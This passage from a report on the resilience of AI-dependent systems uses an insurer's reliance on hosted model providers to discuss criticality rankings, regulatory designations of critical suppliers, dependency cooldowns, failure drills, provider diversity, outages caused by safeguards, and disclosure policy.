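score = (1/Σαᵢ) × Σ αᵢ log(1 + Sᵢ)/log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))

The logarithms keep one very large number from dominating the score. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, lists the ten original signals in *the critical curl*. Nine describe the project's age, activity or contributors. Only one, the number of times other projects mention the project in their change histories, reflects how much other software depends on it. A small, quiet library that thousands of companies use could therefore get a low score.

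| | 2015 census | Harvard and Linux Foundation censuses | Criticality score before the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j (2021) | Absent | Not in the top ten published in 2020, 38th in one list published after the incident | No dated score on record |
| XZ Utils (2024) | 254th of 428 | Mostly out of scope, as a system tool | No dated score on record |
| Trivy (2026) | Did not exist | Out of scope, as a scanner used during builds | No dated score on record |
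| LiteLLM (2026) | Did not exist | Too new for the first two versions | No dated score on record |

The last column can't count as a success or a failure without scores archived before each incident. Saving the rankings now would allow a proper test on future incidents. A third Harvard census appeared in 2024, using data from 2023. LiteLLM was first released in 2023, so it was unlikely to rank high, yet it was widely used by the time of the March 2026 attack. For AI software, a census that takes a year or more to publish can miss the whole period in which a library becomes critical.

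The rankings also disagree with one another. Plate (2022), in *Apples and apples?*, calculated criticality scores for 1,342 of the packages in the second census. The scores averaged 0.45, with a minimum of 0.02, and relatively few of the packages' projects were among the 200 that scored highest in their programming language. One reason is that the score can count only open-source projects that depend on a package, so it would miss the insurer's own systems, while the census included companies' private applications.

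### How regulators choose critical suppliers

DORA, the EU law that requires financial firms to register their technology contracts, lets the three European supervisory authorities place critical suppliers under direct oversight. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities started with data from those registers and assessed how critical each supplier was. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* adds that a supplier has six weeks to object, and that purely domestic suppliers and financial firms that serve other financial firms are exempt.

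DORA sets four criteria:

- how far a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how important the supplier's financial customers are to the system
- how much those customers rely on it for critical functions
- how hard it would be to replace

All four concern the consequences of a failure, not its likelihood, so the result is closer to risk achievement worth than to Fussell–Vesely importance. That seems sensible, because people know so little about how likely a large cloud company is to fail.

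The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud companies, data-centre operators, network providers and suppliers of specialised financial technology. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. The list included no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop them.

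In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate. Under the law, it considers how material a supplier's services are to essential financial activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. Disruption at a supplier that many firms share could affect several firms or markets at once, as the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Again, none is a specialist AI developer. Lewis Silkin expects further designations as the regime develops (*UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026).

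Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) connects Britain's decision to designate its first critical third parties with a recommendation in a January 2026 report on AI in financial services by Parliament's Treasury Committee. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) also points to the October 2025 cloud outage, which affected many financial firms.

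People already knew that Amazon's cloud was important before that outage, but even an accurate list of important companies would not have identified the address record that failed. Designating a company does give supervisors the power to request information from it. The insurer couldn't find out where its providers' machines were, but a supervisor with authority over a data-centre operator may be able to. However, if provider A is a specialist developer that rents its machines from a designated cloud company, the supervisors oversee the cloud company directly but oversee A only through A's customers.

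### Scarce effort and false confidence

Supporters of rankings point out that nobody can secure everything. Brookings argues for setting priorities in open-source security, and OpenSSF's Alpha-Omega project, which funds security work on important software, uses both the second census and the criticality score as starting points. Haugen and Rausand similarly recommend that analysts begin with rough estimates, calculate Birnbaum importance, and then look for better figures only where they would change the result. With this approach, the insurer would rightly spend more time on the gateway's failure rate than on provider B's.

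Nesbitt objects that people stop looking at the bottom half of a sorted list. The number used to sort it can also be badly wrong without appearing so. He cites a dashboard that reported 10,467 downloads of curl in a year. The figure was accurate for the few channels that publish download counts, but curl comes with every version of Linux, and most copies never pass through those channels. Sorting projects by this figure would have put one of the most widely used programs in the world near the bottom.

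Better rankings would not prevent every failure, because a project can be assessed correctly and still get little help. The 2015 census ranked libxml2, a library with few contributors, 148th and gave it 8 points, which Nesbitt considers an accurate assessment. Little help followed, and ten years later its only maintainer stepped down after complaining that unpaid work on security reports had become a part-time job.

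The insurer's figures suggest that both sides are partly right. If the insurer trusts its incomplete map and halves the gateway's downtime, it avoids about 53 minutes of outages a year, whether or not the data centre is on the map, so the ranking was useful for choosing what to fix. But the insurer then expects 1.1 hours of downtime a year when the true figure is 5.4. Relying on the ranking becomes harmful if the insurer drops its manual procedure for urgent claims because 1.1 hours seems tolerable.

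Rankings are therefore much better evidence for working on the top components than for neglecting the bottom ones. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the experts who use rankings also see how the order changes under other assumptions and methods. The most useful such test for the insurer is to calculate the ranking twice, once assuming the two unknown sites are separate buildings and once assuming they are the same building. The gateway ranks first in one version and second in the other, so the insurer has good reason to keep asking A and B where their machines are.

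## Reducing coupling when the critical link is unknown

While the insurer waits for A and B to answer, it can compare possible safeguards on both versions of its map. With no new safeguard, the customer agent is down for 2.0 hours a year if A and B are in separate buildings and 6.3 hours if they share one.

| Safeguard | Downtime avoided, separate buildings | Downtime avoided, shared building |
|---|---|---|
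| Halve the gateway's downtime | 0.9 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Add provider C in another building | 0.2 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Have staff answer urgent questions by hand | Up to 2.0 hours | Up to 6.3 hours |

When nobody knows which link is critical, it makes sense to start with safeguards that help on every plausible map. The manual procedure ranks first on both maps because it works whatever has failed, though it covers only urgent questions. The benefit of provider C is less certain. It saves 13 minutes a year if A and B are already separate, but only 11 if C rents space in a building that A and B share.

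### Six safeguards and their tests

| Safeguard | Coupling it weakens | Main cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and approvers for each system | One theft or mistake reaches every system | More keys to manage, and a third trained engineer | Try to update the fraud checker with triage's key, which should fail |
| Delayed adoption of new versions | A bad release reaches all three systems at once | Ordinary fixes arrive days late | Put a harmless new version in an internal registry and check that nothing installs it early |
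| Staged releases | The insurer's own bad change reaches everything | Slower changes, with two versions running | Release a broken version to the first stage and see whether the rollout stops |
| Limits on retries | One provider's outage overloads the gateway or the backup | A few requests fail that another attempt would have saved | Block A and count the requests |
| Manual fallback | All three systems need hosted models | Staff time and practice | Have staff decide real claims without a model |
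| A backup in a separate failure domain | The main system and its backup fail together | A second contract and a second set of instructions to maintain | Trace both supply chains, then switch over |

Separate approvers help only if no single account can override both, as one could at LiteLLM in October. Dividing the keys also means that one engineer's illness could leave a system nobody can repair. An emergency key solves that problem but is itself a shared credential, so it belongs in a safe, with an alarm that sounds when anyone uses it.

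Delaying the adoption of new releases works because people usually find malicious ones quickly. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing software updates, now waits at least three days before suggesting a new version, unless the update fixes a security flaw. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Datadog Security Labs calculates that even a 12-hour delay would have blocked two of the best-known attacks. Both malicious LiteLLM releases were gone within three hours. The first prompted Willison (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, to recommend delays again that day. He was responding to a review of the same title by Nesbitt (2026), which found that many package tools already support them.

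A delay does little against a backdoor that stays dormant, like the one in XZ Utils, and Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to start waiting until the delay has passed. Sonatype, which sells supply-chain security software, adds in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* that a waiting period delays urgent fixes as well as malicious releases. Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to install new releases first. That is partly true, but researchers and automated scanners can examine a release during the delay without any customer running it.

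Delaying a security fix leaves a known flaw open, but former security officials said in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. The insurer could skip the waiting period for a security fix but still install it on one system first.

Staged releases work only if the pause between stages is longer than a fault takes to appear. On 11 December 2024 OpenAI installed a new monitoring service on all its server clusters in 29 minutes. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the service overloaded the software that manages the clusters, which OpenAI's other services needed to find one another. But saved copies of the addresses kept working for about 20 minutes, so most failures appeared only when the rollout was nearly finished. An earlier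 trial had found nothing because the test cluster was too small.

Most of the benefit of retrying comes from the first retry. If 1% of requests fail at random, one retry leaves 1 failure in 10,000. Two more would reduce that to 1 in 100 million, an improvement nobody would notice, but in an outage the three retries would quadruple the load. The insurer could let only the gateway retry, limit it to one retry per request, and have it stop retrying when more than 10% of requests are failing. The load would then rise by at most about 10%.

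A manual fallback must not depend on the systems it replaces. For example, if the list of on-call claims handlers is in an email account, an email outage on the same day would make the fallback useless. The handlers also need regular practice, because people who have not sorted a claim for two years will be slow.

Checking whether a backup shares a failure domain with the main system involves more than confirming that they are in different buildings. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025) points out that servers in different countries can fail together if they get their settings from the same configuration system. The insurer's two providers might also depend on the same login service, or on the same company credit card that is about to expire.

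A locally saved file can be a useful backup. On 30 September 2026, some network gateways in Microsoft's Azure cloud couldn't fetch their settings. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they returned to the last working settings from their local copies and reconnected, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). The insurer could also keep a local copy of its own gateway's settings, as long as it deletes any cancelled keys from that copy.

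### A failure drill for the insurer

In a failure drill, engineers switch off a dependency to see what else stops. After its December 2024 outage, OpenAI promised drills in which its servers must keep working without the management software, and others in which engineers release a bad change to check that their tools reverse it. ilert's *OpenAI* draws a similar lesson from a July 2026 outage, in which the loss of one regional copy of an identity database disrupted ChatGPT and Codex.

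The insurer could run its drill as follows.

1. Choose a weekday morning when the fraud checker is busy. Have an engineer ready to reconnect everything, and stop at once if a payment goes out without its fraud check.
2. Send 5% of the customer agent's traffic to B for ten minutes.
3. Block A at the gateway for an hour. Triage has no fallback, so staff sort urgent claims by hand.
4. Block B as well for 30 minutes, which leaves all three systems without a model.
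5. Reconnect B, then A, and watch the backlog clear.

| Check | Pass | Fail, and what to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to B | The customer agent answers again within a minute | It takes longer or needs an engineer: repair the switch |
| Fraud checker while only A is blocked | B refuses none of its requests | B refuses any: raise the cap or give the fraud checker priority |
| Retries | At most 1.1 requests for each question | More: find which program is retrying |
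| Answers from B | At least 95 of 100 prepared questions right, with no false promise of payment | Fewer, or any false promise: rewrite the instructions for B |
| Manual work | Staff decide every urgent claim within two hours | Any takes longer: train more staff |
| Recovery | The backlog clears within an hour, and every held claim gets its fraud check | It grows after reconnection, or a claim skips the check: release held work more slowly |

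These thresholds are only examples. The insurer should set its own before the drill, because it's tempting to excuse a near miss afterwards.

One clean drill is weak evidence that a fallback works, because a fallback that fails one time in five will still pass a single drill 80% of the time. The insurer would need 14 clean drills in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in five, which would take three and a half years at one drill a quarter.

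A drill also tests only the failure it simulates. Blocking A at the gateway leaves B running even if the two share a building, so the insurer could pass every check and still lose both providers in a fire. The insurer is also the only customer moving to B during the drill, whereas in a real outage A's other customers may arrive in the same few minutes and B may have no room. A contract for reserved capacity would help, but the insurer can't test whether B would honour it under that load.

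Slow data corruption is harder still to rehearse, because nothing shuts down. Suppose the insurer keeps 30 daily backups of its policy index and takes 45 days to notice a wrong flood policy. Every backup then contains the mistake. Keeping some monthly copies would solve this. The insurer can also plant a harmless error in a test index and time how long someone takes to find it. It should also repeat the drill with a stand-in for A that returns garbled answers, since a gateway that switches only when A stops responding may never switch.

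### Diversity against standardisation

A second provider is the most expensive of these safeguards, and security experts have argued for more than twenty years about whether such diversity is worth the cost. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), by Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and others, warned that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and were therefore vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time.

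*Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) presents the cases for and against diversity in computer systems. Geer separated irreplaceable systems, such as an airport's radar, from ordinary computers. The owner of an irreplaceable system can pay for copies and layers of defence. Among ordinary computers, the danger is a cascade, in which each infected machine attacks others. Cascades spread most easily when all the machines are alike. Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money and adds complexity. He noted that airlines standardise their fleets to save on purchase and maintenance, although one design defect could then ground every aircraft.

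Cowan (2003) argues in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness* that using different systems helps against random, independent faults, but an intelligent attacker can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one, and the defender also pays about twice as much.

By 2010 Schneier himself had doubts. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, gave three flaws in the original argument:

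- Computers with the same software still differ in their settings, networks and defences. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.
- Diversity takes expertise. One system that experts have secured is safer than two that less skilled staff have set up.
- Two systems are little better than one, and a network with both is open to attacks on either.

Schneier's first point is weaker for hosted AI models. Customers write their own instructions and filters, but everyone who calls a given version of provider A's model shares it, and A can change it for all of them at once. The second point applies fully to an insurer with two engineers. The third is true of a population, since an attack on one of two products can still hit half the users. But it's wrong about outages for a single user who can switch, because that user loses service only when both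 products fail.

Whether a second provider helps against an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. If each provider has a 1% chance a year of leaking the insurer's data, and the leaks are independent, using both raises the chance of a leak to about 2%. But an attacker who wants to stop the customer agent has to disable both providers or something they share. The insurer could therefore use both providers to answer general questions and keep medical records with only one.

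There seems to be no published comparison of downtime at companies that use one model and companies that use several, but the uptime figures from September suggest that using several has a large benefit. At those rates, ChatGPT alone would be down for 32 hours a year. A customer who could switch instantly between ChatGPT and Claude would be without both for 11 minutes a year if the outages were independent, or about three and a half hours if a tenth of ChatGPT's downtime were shared. On 3 September alone, the reported problems with the two services overlapped for at least 34 minutes, although neither service was down for everyone. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* describes this overlap as a weak spot in companies' plans for switching between AI services.

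Using several models can also add a shared component, such as a gateway that holds the keys to every provider. A second model is much less useful for catching wrong answers than for covering outages. The nine judges described earlier, for example, counted for only about two independent votes.

The calculation is different for society as a whole. Suppose 1,000 insurers can either all use one provider that is down 0.1% of the time or spread across ten providers that are each down 0.5% of the time.

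| | One excellent provider | Ten ordinary providers |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime for each insurer | 9 hours a year | 44 hours a year |
| Total across all insurers | 8,760 hours | 43,800 hours |
| Insurers down in a typical outage | 1,000 | 100 |

Each insurer would sensibly choose the excellent provider. Society would be better off with the ten providers only if 1,000 insurers failing together did much more than ten times the harm of 100 failing together. That could be true after a flood, when customers have nowhere else to go, but is less likely on an ordinary day. No insurer has a reason to pay to prevent this extra harm, so private decisions will tend to produce more standardisation than is best for society.

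A middle course is to vary one product from copy to copy. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code to make it harder for attacks to spread. Geer felt "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Customers got some diversity without learning a second system. The closest equivalent for AI would be for one developer to train several models that make different mistakes.

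### When protective systems cause the outage

Safeguards add couplings of their own. They often reach every part of a system, act automatically and operate mostly when something has already gone wrong.

Microsoft's email outage of 12 November 2026 is the clearest recent example. A bug from July made the gateway servers that handle connections to its email service freeze under heavy load. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Office Watch, 2026) reports that nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was out of use that day, and that traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the same servers about 15 hours earlier. When American demand peaked, some servers froze. The automatic failover system moved their traffic to healthy servers, which then froze too, and in under two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. A system for keeping failures within one region also failed. *Microsoft's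 Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists that failure among the main causes.

Overload also hampered recovery, since waiting traffic swamped each server as soon as it restarted. Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault, but its final *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. The final report adds that the servers could normally have coped with the reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and peak demand together. They would therefore probably have passed a drill held before July.

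Other kinds of protection have failed in similar ways:

- **Monitoring.** OpenAI installed its monitoring service in December 2024 to improve reliability. Engineers identified the cause within minutes but couldn't remove the service, because it had overloaded the controls they needed to remove it. Full recovery took more than four hours.
- **Attack defences.** In July 2024 attackers flooded Azure with traffic. Microsoft's initial finding, as iTnews' *Microsoft DDoS defence error amplifies attack impact on Azure services* reports, was that an error in its defences had made the attack's effects worse.
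- **Circuit breakers.** These pause a process to prevent further damage. In March 2026 one had paused the system that assigns computers to OpenAI's models, while other software kept adding changes to the queue. When the breaker released, all the changes ran at once and took many model servers out of use, causing about 30 minutes of errors, according to OpenAI (2026).

Hochstein (2026), in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, notes that when any security check breaks, the system must either let everyone through or block everyone. When the insurer's fraud checker is down, paying every claim invites fraud and holding every claim hurts honest customers, so a reasonable rule might be to pay claims under €500 and hold the rest. Hochstein also suspects that many major outages begin when someone tries to fix a minor one by hand, which is a good reason to rehearse repairs as well as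 failures.

These cases suggest some limits on failover. Automatic switching should stop and alert a person if the backup starts failing too, work should return gradually after an outage, and engineers need a way to reach the system that doesn't go through the system itself. The cases don't show that the insurer would be safer without failover, because companies rarely publish reports about the days when it worked. The Azure gateways that returned to saved settings are an exception.

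### Measures that no single user can take

The insurer can't make A and B name their building or bring more providers into the market. Four proposals would address such problems through law or collective action.

*Supplier disclosure* would require A and B to tell customers which companies and sites they depend on, directly or indirectly. It is the only one of the four measures that would reveal the shared building before a fire. It would go further than the European registers, which don't record buildings. It would also have to cover cloud companies, because A may not know which buildings it depends on.

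Under *joint incident reporting*, all the companies affected by an outage would report times and causes to one body, which could compare them. This might have settled whether a single site caused Claude and Grok to fail together in September, and it could have replaced the seven weeks of separate statements about Irregular. Telecommunications companies must already report outages, and an article in ProMarket, an outlet on competition and regulation, suggests treating cloud providers the same way. But reports arrive only after a failure, and companies may write less if they expect lawsuits.

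*Interoperability rules* would make it easier to switch providers. A common interface could become a monoculture too, but Sommerfeld (2003) argues in *Monoculture* that shared implementations are more dangerous than shared protocols, because most exploitable flaws come from how people write the software. A common interface with several separate implementations therefore seems fairly safe to share. It would help the insurer less than it might expect, though, because most of the six weeks needed to replace A in claims triage are spent on retesting, which a new model needs whatever its interface.

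*Competition policy* tries to reduce the concentration itself. Mir's *Outage Chaos* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls for antitrust enforcement and interoperability requirements to reduce reliance on a few cloud companies. CyberScoop reports that after the October 2025 AWS outage, a letter to the head of the US Federal Trade Commission complained of a "precarious overreliance" on them. ProMarket's article objects that antitrust law exists to punish abuse of market power, not to require resilience, and that a court can find a monopoly without breaking it up. More competitors also wouldn't necessarily mean more data centers, since ten new AI companies could all rent from one owner. *Systemically Important Technology*, in the *Texas Law Review*, proposes borrowing from the rules that financial regulators developed after the global financial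 crisis, which address what happens if an important firm fails.

Disclosure looks like the best place to start. It's cheaper than restructuring a market, and without it neither customers nor regulators can tell whether a new provider is a real alternative.

### Whether a public map would help attackers

The obvious objection to disclosure is that attackers can read it too. A public map showing that one building serves both A and B would identify a place where a single attack could stop hundreds of companies. It would also save an attacker the months of research that the insurer has been unable to complete.

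One reply is that determined attackers can already find much of this information. For example, LiteLLM's build script was public, and so were the names of Irregular's largest customers. Defenders may also gain more from the information than attackers, because they need to know about every weak link, while an attacker needs only one. The Internet Society, a non-profit, notes that organisations often don't understand their full dependency map, and they can't protect links they don't know about.

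These replies are convincing for software, because a vulnerable library is easy to find by scanning and its users can replace it within days of learning about the problem. The replies are much weaker for buildings, power supplies and the names of people with administrator access, because an attacker may not know these details and the defender can't change them quickly.

Information withheld from the public can still be shared with some parties, however. Companies could publish their software components, give customers the names of important suppliers in confidence, and send site addresses only to a supervisor. The supervisor's collection would itself be a valuable target, so it should hold no passwords or technical settings, and different staff could look after different sectors. The supervisor could still publish totals, such as the share of insurers whose main and backup models run in one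 building, without saying where the building is.
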